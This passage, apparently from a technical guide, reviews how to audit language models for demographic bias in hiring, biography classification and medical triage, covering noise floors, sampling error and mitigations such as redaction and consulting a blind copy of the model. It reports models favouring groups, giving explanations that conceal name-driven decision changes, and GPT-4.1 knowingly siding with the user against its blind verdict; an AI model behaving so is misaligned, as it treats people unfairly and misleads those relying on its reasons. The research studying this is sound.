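To measure inconsistency, the tester sends the same text several times and records how often the answers differ. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 invented medical cases, repeating each up to ten times. Answers to identical calls differed 8.7% of the time for the main model, and between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time across six models. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the differences for three of four models run on the researchers' own computer. Answers from a model on a commercial service still differed 2.3% of the time, probably because small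 rounding differences depend on which other requests the service is processing at the same time.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how this noise combines with a real effect. Let p be the probability that the model answers "surgeon" for the female version, and q the probability for the male version. Two calls with the female version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two calls with the male version with probability 2q(1 − q). The expected flip rate between the versions is

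½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the average noise is 0.49 and the expected flip rate is 0.50. A real difference of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate. A flip rate close to the average noise is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair, and the direction of the flips is much more informative.

A flip rate well above the noise floor can also mislead, because a model can answer identical texts identically and still react to any change in wording. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% of its judgements when demographic details changed and 9.00% when nothing did, so most of its flips were probably noise. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the rates were 10.57% and 0%, which the paper treats as evidence of systematic bias, but repeated calls can't rule out a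 reaction to the rewording itself. A tester therefore needs to measure the effect of a matched paraphrase as well as the noise from repeated calls. Yang and colleagues compared 24 results with both baselines. Fourteen exceeded the noise from repeated calls, but only two of those also exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase.

Repeated calls can also show whether the flips in result C are real. The tester calls the model several times with each version and splits the calls into two halves. If the biographies in which men did better in one half are mostly the same ones in the other half, the model is treating some individuals differently in a consistent way. Several independent rewrites of each biography are better still, because an effect that depends on one odd phrase won't recur in all of them. Where a service allows it, the tester can also reduce noise by using the same random seed for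 both versions, as in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

### Comparing scores

A score or probability can reveal effects that are too small to change an answer. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and swapped the gender in each. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain. But the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer. If a case had started at 50%, the same shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" to 38%.

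The average difference between paired versions is a natural summary, and pairing makes it more precise because each biography is compared with itself. But the average can hide opposite effects, as the average gap in result C does. If half the biographies score 5 points higher when written as a man's and the other half score 5 points lower, the average difference is 0. The tester should therefore also report how much the differences vary and compare that with the variation in the control rewrites.

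### SI-bias and its sampling error

As a formula, with the true occupation as S, Cotta and Maddison's measure is

SI-bias = max over s, z₁ and z₂ of |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₂)|.

For biographies, Ŷ = 1 means that the model answers "surgeon". The tester calculates the gap between men and women separately for surgeons and nurses, and reports the larger absolute value.

Suppose a tester, like Cotta and Maddison, has 50 biographies for each combination of gender and occupation, and the model labels 46 of the male surgeons "surgeon" and 38 of the female ones. The rates are 0.92 and 0.76, so the gap is 0.16. If the gap among nurses is smaller, the SI-bias is 0.16. The standard error of the gap is

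√(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.30. The true gap could be negligible or very large. Halving the standard error would take four times as many biographies.

This calculation is for biographies of different people. If the 46 and 38 came from male and female versions of the same 50 biographies, the tester should calculate the standard error from the pairs, which would give about 0.05 for result A and 0.08 for result B.

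Taking the largest gap also inflates the measured SI-bias. If an unbiased model is right 85% of the time for every group, and there are 50 biographies per combination, each measured gap will differ from zero by about 0.06 on average, purely by chance. The larger of the two gaps will average about 0.08, although the true SI-bias is 0. If the attribute has three values instead of two, there are six gaps, and the largest will average about 0.11. A published SI-bias near 0.10 from a sample this small may therefore reflect only chance.

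The tester can estimate what chance alone would produce by shuffling the gender labels separately among the surgeons and among the nurses, recalculating the SI-bias, and repeating this a thousand times. If 200 of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, chance could easily have produced the real one. Reporting every gap with its sign and confidence interval also helps. Chance findings are a problem in any test with many comparisons. Of the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

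### Counting biographies rather than calls

Several rewrites and repeated calls can turn 100 biographies into thousands of answers, but those answers aren't independent. An unusual career in one biography, for example, can affect the answers to all its versions. Suppose a tester makes ten pairs from each of 100 biographies, and results from the same biography have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 pairs then contain about as much information as 182 independent ones.

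When Żatuchin's re-analysis treated 21,828 choices as independent observations, the models' extra preference for their own text looked highly significant. But the results for combinations of writer and judge varied about four times as much as they would have if the choices were independent. A test that treated each combination as one observation gave a p-value of 0.14.

The noise estimate can also be wrong if it comes from too few source texts. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured the noise on four medical cases and got 13.6%, with no disagreement on two of the six decisions. With 16 cases, they got 8.7%, and every decision showed some disagreement.

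A *clustered bootstrap* handles this by treating each biography as a single unit. The tester draws biographies at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping all of each biography's versions, rewrites and repeated calls together. The tester then recalculates the gap and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the biographies themselves fall into groups, the tester may have to resample whole groups instead. Chen and Xiao resampled whole occupations because candidates for the same job share its requirements, which left them with only 17 units and, as they acknowledge, rough intervals.

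## What tests in hiring and medicine have found

Many published audits use thousands of files made from a few hundred originals, so they need the clustered analysis described above. One of the most thorough used 6,408 job applications made from 801 originals.

### An audit of teacher applications from start to finish

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. The model summarised the candidate's qualifications and recommended for or against hiring on a scale from 1 to 5.

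They first compared the real applicants. GPT-3.5 gave the top score to women more often than to men, and to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white ones. But when they counted scores of 4 and above, white applicants did better, and for scores of 3 and above the groups were about equal. The estimates were imprecise, and they couldn't show whether the model was biased or the applicants differed in their qualifications. To separate the two, the researchers made synthetic files:

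1. They removed addresses, contact details and other people's names from the résumés by hand, then converted all the material to text.
2. Partly by hand and partly automatically, they masked the applicants' names, titles, third-person pronouns and colleges. They put fixed placeholders where an applicant mentioned a husband or wife, being a mother or father, or their own race. They also hid where applicants had worked during college, since a job in another city could contradict the new college.
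3. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), by inserting a matching name, title and pronouns.
4. To find names, they sampled 100,000 from North Carolina's voter file and trained a classifier to predict race and gender from them. They kept the 20 full names that it rated most typical of each combination.
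5. They asked each model for the race and gender of the synthetic applicants. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. The main exceptions were weaker models that refused or wrote nonsense.
6. They collected new scores from eight models and clustered the errors by original application.

Every synthetic applicant had attended one of three large and diverse Texas universities, drawn at random without regard to race. This avoids having to find a white equivalent for Howard University, but the audit can't detect any effect of attending Howard. The recognition rates are far above the 5% to 36% that Tonneau and colleagues measured for names. One likely reason is that Gaebler and colleagues chose full names that gave a strong signal, and added pronouns and titles.

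The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, although these gaps varied more and were smaller for the two Mistral models. The pattern persisted for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. All eight models date from early 2024 or before, so the audit is more useful as a design than as evidence about current models.

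Gaebler and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the real applications with names, pronouns and other obvious cues removed. The disparities between groups barely changed. This result isn't conclusive, because in a leakage test, a classifier trained on the redacted files could still predict race and gender quite accurately. The remaining disparities could come from traces of race and gender, such as a job that mostly women do or a dialect in the interview, or from real differences in qualifications.

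All eight versions of a file contain the same traces, which probably weakens the contrast between them. In the researchers' more extreme example, a system that deleted every name before scoring would pass a name-swapping test perfectly but could still penalise applicants whose race it inferred from the rest of the file.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

A model that treats two names alike in a simple prompt may treat them differently in the prompt an employer actually uses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real information technology résumés, changing only the name, pronouns and email address. The task was to decide whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With the simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates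 was about 2 percentage points or less for all four open models.

Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time, it was 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps reached 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, including when the details came from General Motors or Palantir. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, even though those passages had seemed a likely cause.

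Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the three leading models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. As a rough calculation, suppose all candidates are equally strong and race shifts the log-odds of an interview by a fixed amount. An 11-point gap at a 40% acceptance rate would then shrink to about 5 points at 87%. The measured gap at 87% was only 2 points,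 so stricter selection explains some of the increase but not all of it. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a task in which the model accepts about half the candidates.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a subtler cue by removing the names and adding a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) over those from mostly white ones (Georgetown or Emory). This gap shrank when the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to race using other texts, which is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and not just prestige or region.

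The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For one of these résumés, which described about 20 years of mostly military and government computing work, the model gave two explanations that would each look reasonable on its own. It called the candidate worth interviewing "despite some format issues" when the name was Tamika Williams, but counted the outdated format among its reasons for rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

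### One added line in a triage note

In medicine, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rate the urgency of children's cases in an emergency department, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Ten open models first rated 352 real cases without any social information. The researchers then added one line to each case, such as the child's race, a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, and had the models rate it again. They kept the symptoms word for word the same, and the prompt told the models to base the rating only on the child's clinical condition.

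The researchers set the models to answer deterministically and checked this by running each one five times on the same cases. They excluded one model that gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases. The table shows the results for five of the other models when the added line concerned race or language.

| Model | Rating unchanged | Less urgent | More urgent | Moved by more than one level |
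|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on triage cases | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (text version) | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

Neither size nor medical training made a model's ratings reliably steadier. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, gave identical answers in all five repeated runs but changed 72% of its ratings after a line about race or language was added. Random variation doesn't explain these changes, but adding any other line could have had the same effect.

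The separate results for each line support this caution, because "white" and "English" also changed the ratings. For the basic Qwen2.5-7B, saying that the child was white changed 15.9% of ratings, and saying that the child was Black changed 19.0%. In both cases, the share of ratings that became less urgent exceeded the share that became more urgent by about 2 percentage points. So there is little sign that this model rates Black children as less urgent than white ones, although adding a line about race changes many of its ratings.

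The results for language and housing were different. The same model rated 17.1% of cases as more urgent when the added line listed the patient as needing an interpreter, compared with 4.8% when it listed the patient's language as English. With stable housing, the model rated 18.2% of cases as less urgent and almost none as more urgent, while with homelessness it rated 15.6% as more urgent. Both versions in each comparison had an added line, so the addition of a line can't explain the gap. The higher ratings may reflect caution about vulnerable children, but they would still move other children with the same symptoms down the queue. The audit did not test gender.

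Aljohani and colleagues checked whether the further-trained model's low sensitivity came from ignoring anything added to a case, using additions that should change the rating. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the further-trained model gave a more urgent rating in every case, and the basic version did so in 85.8% of cases. Few of the tests described so far include such a check, although it would be easy to add. In the biography test, for example, the tester could write that Martin performs operations and check whether the model changes its answer to "surgeon".

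Results also depend on the choice of cases. On 245 tidier cases written like those in a training handbook, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same rating after 74% of the added lines about race or language, compared with 47% on the hospital's cases.

### Patient messages with the gender changed

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a full rewriting test. It used patient questions, some from an online forum and some written for fictional cancer patients, and left out conditions that affect mainly one sex. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rewrote the questions to swap or remove the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

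The researchers also made edits unrelated to gender, such as adding typos or extra spaces. For each edit, they recorded how much more often the advice changed than it did when they resent the original message.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos added | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
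| Extra spaces added | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| More colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the advice on managing at home barely more than typos did, and the margins of error were about 3 points. The figures suggest that gender had a larger effect than typos on tests and referrals. But a short program added the typos, whereas a language model changed the gender and may have altered other things too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used the same small model for its rewrites and gave it only a one-sentence instruction to swap the gender and change nothing else. A control rewrite would have helped separate the effect of gender from the effect of any other changes.

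The paper also reports that the changes harmed women more than men. After most of them, the rate at which the models wrongly advised against seeing a clinician rose more for women. This comparison, like the one in *Bias in Bios*, is between different people, so part of the gap may come from the illnesses the patients described. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed gender from the messages and grouped them by the gender each model guessed. Those guesses may also depend on the illness, so it could explain part of these gaps too.

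In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested physicians as well as models. They had GPT-4o change the gender in a larger set of cases, giving it more detailed instructions and a worked example. Ten physicians and five models answered the same three questions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers scored every answer against the majority view of three physicians on the original case.

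After the gender changes, the physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any question. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.3 for MedGemma-27B, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The small change in the physicians' accuracy suggests that the rewriting mostly preserved the medical content. Testers in other fields can run the same check, for example by asking recruiters to judge both sets of biographies.

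These results show that some models are unstable, but not which gender they favour, because the study pools swaps from male to female with swaps from female to male. DeepSeek's accuracy in judging whether the patient should see a clinician fell from 82.8% to 59.6% after a swap and to 59.5% after gender was removed. The similar falls suggest that the model may have reacted to something the rewritten texts had in common rather than to the patient's gender. Reporting the two directions of the swap separately, alongside a control rewrite, would test this explanation.

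The filter for sex-specific conditions also limits what the results cover. Its word list included "thyroid", "ultrasound" and "period", so it removed many cases that could apply to either sex. It also removed conditions such as breast cancer, which men can have too and where assumptions about gender might matter a lot.

### A sentence about somebody else

Adding company details changed the result of a hiring test, but a much smaller addition can have the same effect. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a retitled study of pronoun choice, used 360 short sentences, each about two people. In one, a mechanic calls a customer to say that the repair is finished, and the model must choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The researchers then added a sentence before it, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will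 be ready in the morning. The added pronoun refers to the customer and gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

All five open models tested became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic after reading "her" for the customer. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had a smaller effect. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else the researchers measured, including how feminine people consider the job.

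Without the extra sentence, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles that people rate as feminine. With it, this link remained statistically significant only for Llama 3.1 8B after a masculine pronoun, and was weaker even there. The same models can therefore appear to follow stereotypes when tested on single sentences but show little sign of it when tested on pairs.

Kumar and colleagues used a formal method to separate a general shift towards "he" or "she" from a dependence on the earlier pronoun that no such shift could explain. They found this dependence in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, varying by model, so a tester cannot correct for the context by subtracting a fixed amount.

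The models were fairly small and could answer only "he" or "she", so the effect on hiring or medical decisions is uncertain. Still, a biography often mentions other people, and their pronouns could weaken the contrast the tester is trying to create. If Margaret's biography says that her husband is a teacher and "he" works in Leeds, Martin's will say that his wife is a teacher and "she" works in Leeds, which puts a feminine pronoun in the male version. Leaving out the spouse's pronoun in both versions avoids this. The pronouns of patients and colleagues should be the same in both.

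### Why the directions differ

An earlier hiring study seems to contradict the findings that models favour minority applicants. An and colleagues asked five models to write an email telling an applicant whether they had got the job, without telling the models what the decision was. The prompt gave a first name and sometimes a job title and a level of qualification, but no résumé. Across the seven job settings that all five models received, the highest and lowest group acceptance rates differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models.

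| Study | Decision | How the researchers planted the cue | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | accept or reject, with no résumé | first name | often against Hispanic men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | score for a real application | full name, title and pronouns | for women and minority applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | interview or not, with company details | name and pronouns, or a college | for Black and female candidates |
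| Aljohani and colleagues | urgency of a child's case | one stated line | for homeless patients and those needing an interpreter, in the basic Qwen2.5-7B |

The first two studies both tested GPT-3.5, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. In the emails, it accepted women about 2.3 percentage points more often than men on average, so it favoured women in both studies. The results for ethnicity differed. When scoring teachers, GPT-3.5 favoured Hispanic applicants over white ones. In the emails, it accepted the two groups at almost the same rate overall, but Hispanic women had the highest rate of any group and Hispanic men the lowest. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the task and the cue are more likely causes of the difference, since Gaebler and colleagues supplied a whole application and signalled ethnicity with a surname as well.

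Changing the task alone can change which group a model favors. When the email prompt gave no qualifications, Mistral-7B accepted white women slightly more often than white men (77.3% against 76.5%). When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified" and the names stayed the same, the model accepted white women less often (42.9% against 52.8%). Karvonen and Marks also kept the model and the résumés fixed when they added the company details.

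Gao, Jiang and Yan's comparison of fourteen models showed that other differences come from the models. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the final stage of training, in which developers steer a model towards desirable answers, can leave biases that are hard to predict. This could explain why some models favour the groups that human employers have tended to reject, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

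The effect of the cue shows most clearly when the model and the task stay fixed. Tonneau and colleagues' study compared racial cues this way and found that they often led to different conclusions. In Karvonen and Marks's study, however, names and colleges had effects in the same direction. The triage audit used texts that stated each attribute outright, so its results might not hold when a surname or an accent only implies the attribute.

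Most of the models in these audits date from 2023 to 2025. In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models and found no clear differences between groups. The models may have improved, but the task may also have failed to bring out differences. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt included details about a company.

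## Whether rewriting works better than telling the model to ignore the attribute

Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate in every prompt of their hiring test, and the models still favoured some groups once the prompt described a real company. But an instruction adds only a few words to a prompt, whereas rewriting takes extra calls to a model. Rewriting therefore has to work clearly better than an instruction to be worth using as a remedy.

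### What the instructions say

Most later studies borrow their instructions from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). That paper tested Claude 2.0 on 9,450 yes-or-no questions about people. The questions covered 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Without special instructions, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over white men, and was less favourable to people over 60.

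Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. In one, they told the model that the profile included protected characteristics only because of "a technical quirk in our system", that using them was illegal, and that it should decide as if it had seen a redacted version. The average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 54%. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the researchers thought the instruction offered a good trade-off.

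A high correlation between the model's answers with and without the instruction is weak evidence that the instruction left the decisions unchanged. If the instruction made every answer more favourable by the same amount, the correlation would hardly change, but many refusals would become approvals. The old decisions are also a poor standard, because they contain the bias that the instruction is supposed to remove.

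### The results of OOC prompting

Cotta and Maddison compared OOC prompting, which hides the attribute and then adds a random one, with six of these instructions and with a plain request to think step by step. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on five collections of real and synthetic texts. The collections gave nine pairs of collection and attribute, such as online comments and race, and so 27 settings across the three models. They estimated the SI-bias in each setting from 200 texts, balanced by attribute and by S.

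OOC prompting had a lower SI-bias than the plain prompt in 23 of the 27 settings. Asking the model to think about how to avoid stereotypes lowered the bias in 14. Asking it to think step by step lowered the bias in 13 by Cotta and Maddison's count, although their printed figures give 14. They tested the four instructions about demographics in 24 settings, leaving out the product reviews, where the attribute is sentiment. Each of these instructions lowered the bias in only 8 to 10 of the 24.

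The table gives the average over those 24 settings, calculated from the published figures, and the results for biographies.

| Prompt | Average SI-bias | Biographies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Biographies, GPT-4 Turbo | Biographies, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| Demographics must not matter | 0.13 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.247 |
| Discrimination is illegal | 0.14 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.248 |
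| Decide as if redacted | 0.12 | 0.140 | 0.085 | 0.207 |
| Illegal, and decide as if redacted | 0.13 | 0.163 | 0.147 | 0.227 |
| Be unbiased | 0.13 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.168 |
| Think about avoiding stereotypes | 0.11 | 0.120 | 0.206 | 0.148 |
| Think step by step | 0.11 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| OOC prompting | 0.07 | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.064 |

The four instructions to disregard demographics did not help on average, and all of them increased Llama's bias on biographies. Asking the models to think step by step, without mentioning fairness, worked better. On biographies, this matched OOC prompting for GPT-4 Turbo and came close for the other two models.

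#### Which differences are large enough to trust

Most of the individual differences are too small to establish with a sample of this size. There are about 50 biographies for each combination of gender and occupation, so changing one label shifts the gap by 0.02. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 0.104 to 0.083 therefore amounts to about one changed label, and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.064 to about five. A single gap has a standard error of around 0.07, so none of the three improvements on biographies is convincing by itself. The margins printed beside the OOC figures are 0.019 or less, too small to include the sampling error from choosing the biographies.

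The failures are no more conclusive. Llama's bias on clinical notes stayed at 0.200. Its racial bias in the yes-or-no decision questions rose from 0.030 to 0.050, a difference of two answers in a hundred. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse on gender by one answer in a hundred, and GPT-4 Turbo didn't change.

A few improvements are less likely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias fell from 0.340 to 0.060 on religion in comments and from 0.600 to 0.190 on sentiment in reviews. Overall, OOC prompting improved 23 settings and worsened only two, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. The settings aren't independent, because the same collections recur with each model, but that is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. It seems safe to conclude that OOC prompting reduced bias in these models, although the size of the reduction for any one attribute is much less certain.

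Cotta and Maddison took the decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' collection, which also contains many errors, as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) later reported. A language model had written the versions for different groups, and 91% of the sets meant to differ only in race also differed in other ways. In a question about access to a secure network, the version about a 50-year-old white man contained garbled pronouns such as "theyhe", while the version about a Black man of the same age did not. In another question, "yes" meant suspending the person's account, although "yes" was supposed to be good for the person. Cotta and Maddison used both kinds of question and pooled them with three others. If a model consistently disfavoured one group, it would say "yes" to that group more often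 about suspensions and less often about everything else, so part of its bias would cancel out in the pooled results.

#### Accuracy and the missing comparison

OOC prompting usually changed the F1 scores very little. The anti-bias instructions reduced accuracy more, and their effects were less predictable. Cotta and Maddison repeated the comparison on four Qwen 1.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. OOC prompting reduced bias at almost every size, but the two strongest alternatives did not.

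Their experiment with irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for koalas, also tested an instruction to be unbiased. The instruction made gpt-4o-mini's answers more consistent than the plain prompt did in one of three tasks. OOC prompting made them more consistent in all three, regardless of how many background facts the secret information included. Each task had only eight combinations of those facts, so a change in one combination moves the share of consistent answers by 12.5 percentage points.

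A model can treat groups equally and still react to gender. Suppose it labels a borderline biography "surgeon" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. If the biography is rewritten three times, each time with a gender picked at random, the majority label will be "surgeon" half the time, whatever the subject's actual gender. Men and women then have the same chance of each label, but two people with equivalent biographies can get different labels by luck, which would be hard to justify to an applicant who lost out.

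A simpler remedy is to stop after the first rewrite and ask the model to decide from the obfuscated text. Cotta and Maddison didn't compare their method with this one, so we can't tell from their results whether adding a random gender works better than only hiding the real one.

### Answers from a model that never saw the attribute

Christian and Mazor did examine hidden attributes. They kept 65 of the decision scenarios, corrected them, and turned each into a template so that the versions differed only in race, gender and the grammar that goes with them. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that used "they" and mentioned neither attribute. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1.

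The blind version shows exactly how the model would have answered without the information, which nobody can find out for a human decision-maker. Christian and Mazor measured how far each answer was from the blind one in *logits*, the unit of log-odds. From an even chance, a shift of 1 logit towards "yes" raises the probability of "yes" to 73%, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98%.

| What the model received | Distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
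|---|---|---|
| Full text, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full text, then the redacted text in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the instruction that described blindness most directly moved them furthest. Yet the instructions also partly reduced the average differences between groups. Both could happen because the instructions changed the answers for everyone. Qwen, for example, said "yes" more readily under all three. This would help applicants of any race, but it isn't what the model would have decided without knowing their race. Tamkin and colleagues' correlation could easily miss such a shift.

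The average can also hide cases where the instruction reverses the direction of the bias. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

A large distance here doesn't always mean a different decision. A move from 8 logits to 12 counts as 4, although the answer is a near-certain "yes" both times. The blind answers also seem to come from prompts without the added instructions. If so, part of the distance comes from the extra wording and not from race or gender. Adding the same instruction to the blind text would have measured that part. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a model can work out its own blind answer when asked.

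#### Why the redacted text needs a fresh context

In the test shown in the last row of the table, the user gave the model the full scenario and asked it to remove race and gender. Christian and Mazor supplied a correct redaction as the model's reply, so poor rewriting can't explain the result. The user then told the model to think only about the redacted text and imagine that it had never seen the original. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the model's answers were much further from its blind answers than they were with no intervention.

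A language model calculates its answer from everything in the conversation. Telling it to forget the original text doesn't remove that text, so race and gender can still affect the answer. If someone has a model redact a biography and then asks "nurse or surgeon?" in the same chat, the model still has the original biography in its input. To remove race and gender, the redacted text has to be sent alone in a new call.

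#### What models did with a copy of themselves

Christian and Mazor next gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The models rarely used it on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When told not to discriminate, the models hardly ever used the tool.

The models' redactions were often incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent under the "ignore" instruction and 18% under "if you didn't know". Qwen left them in 78% and 65%, respectively. Sometimes the models also sent the description without the question, as if the copy receiving it had access to the earlier conversation. A dedicated rewriter with precise instructions would probably do better, and a search for pronouns would catch most of these failures.

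To separate poor redaction from poor use of the result, the researchers then supplied a correct redaction and showed each model its blind copy's "yes" or "no" answer. Both models mostly adopted that answer. This brought their final answers closer to the blind ones than any other intervention did, and the final answers no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models didn't always defer to the blind verdict. In a separate test on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor read this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. When the aim is to correct the bias, there is little reason to give the model that choice, since whoever runs the system can take the blind answer as final.

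### Removing only what the answer doesn't need

Hiding an attribute everywhere can damage questions that depend on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tried to remove it only where it makes no difference. They studied people who mention something about themselves when asking a factual question, such as a high school student who wants to know which countries use the euro. Their system works in three stages:

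1. A small model finds references to the user's identity, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
2. The language model deletes the irrelevant references, keeping any it is unsure about, and answers the rewritten question.
3. Optionally, it adapts the style to the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

They tested 18 identities on four sets of questions and measured the average distance between each identity's score and the mean over all 18. Across three open models, the system reduced this spread by 66.3% on average. A system prompt that told the models not to use or assume any identity was less reliable. It reduced the spread by 11% on a test of common misconceptions and by 73% on general knowledge, but increased it by 11% on a test of whether the models refused harmful requests.

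The problem was smaller than the percentages suggest. On the misconceptions test, Llama 3.3 70B's spread fell from 0.89 percentage points to 0.15, or from about seven of the 790 questions to about one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent commercial model, rewriting reduced the spread from 0.59 points to 0.11, while the instruction reduced it to 0.56. Some reduction is also almost automatic, because deleting "I am a high school student" from one prompt and "I am a PhD student" from another leaves the same question.

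Deleting the identity did little harm to accuracy. Llama scored 80.5% on the misconceptions test after rewriting and 80.3% on questions that had never mentioned an identity. On general knowledge, the scores were 49.1% and 50.1%, respectively. Two of the researchers read 500 rewritten questions and accepted 98.8%. One rejected rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Most of these questions had an obviously irrelevant phrase at the front, so a biography or a medical note would be a much harder test of the relevance check.

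#### Letting the explanation decide what to remove

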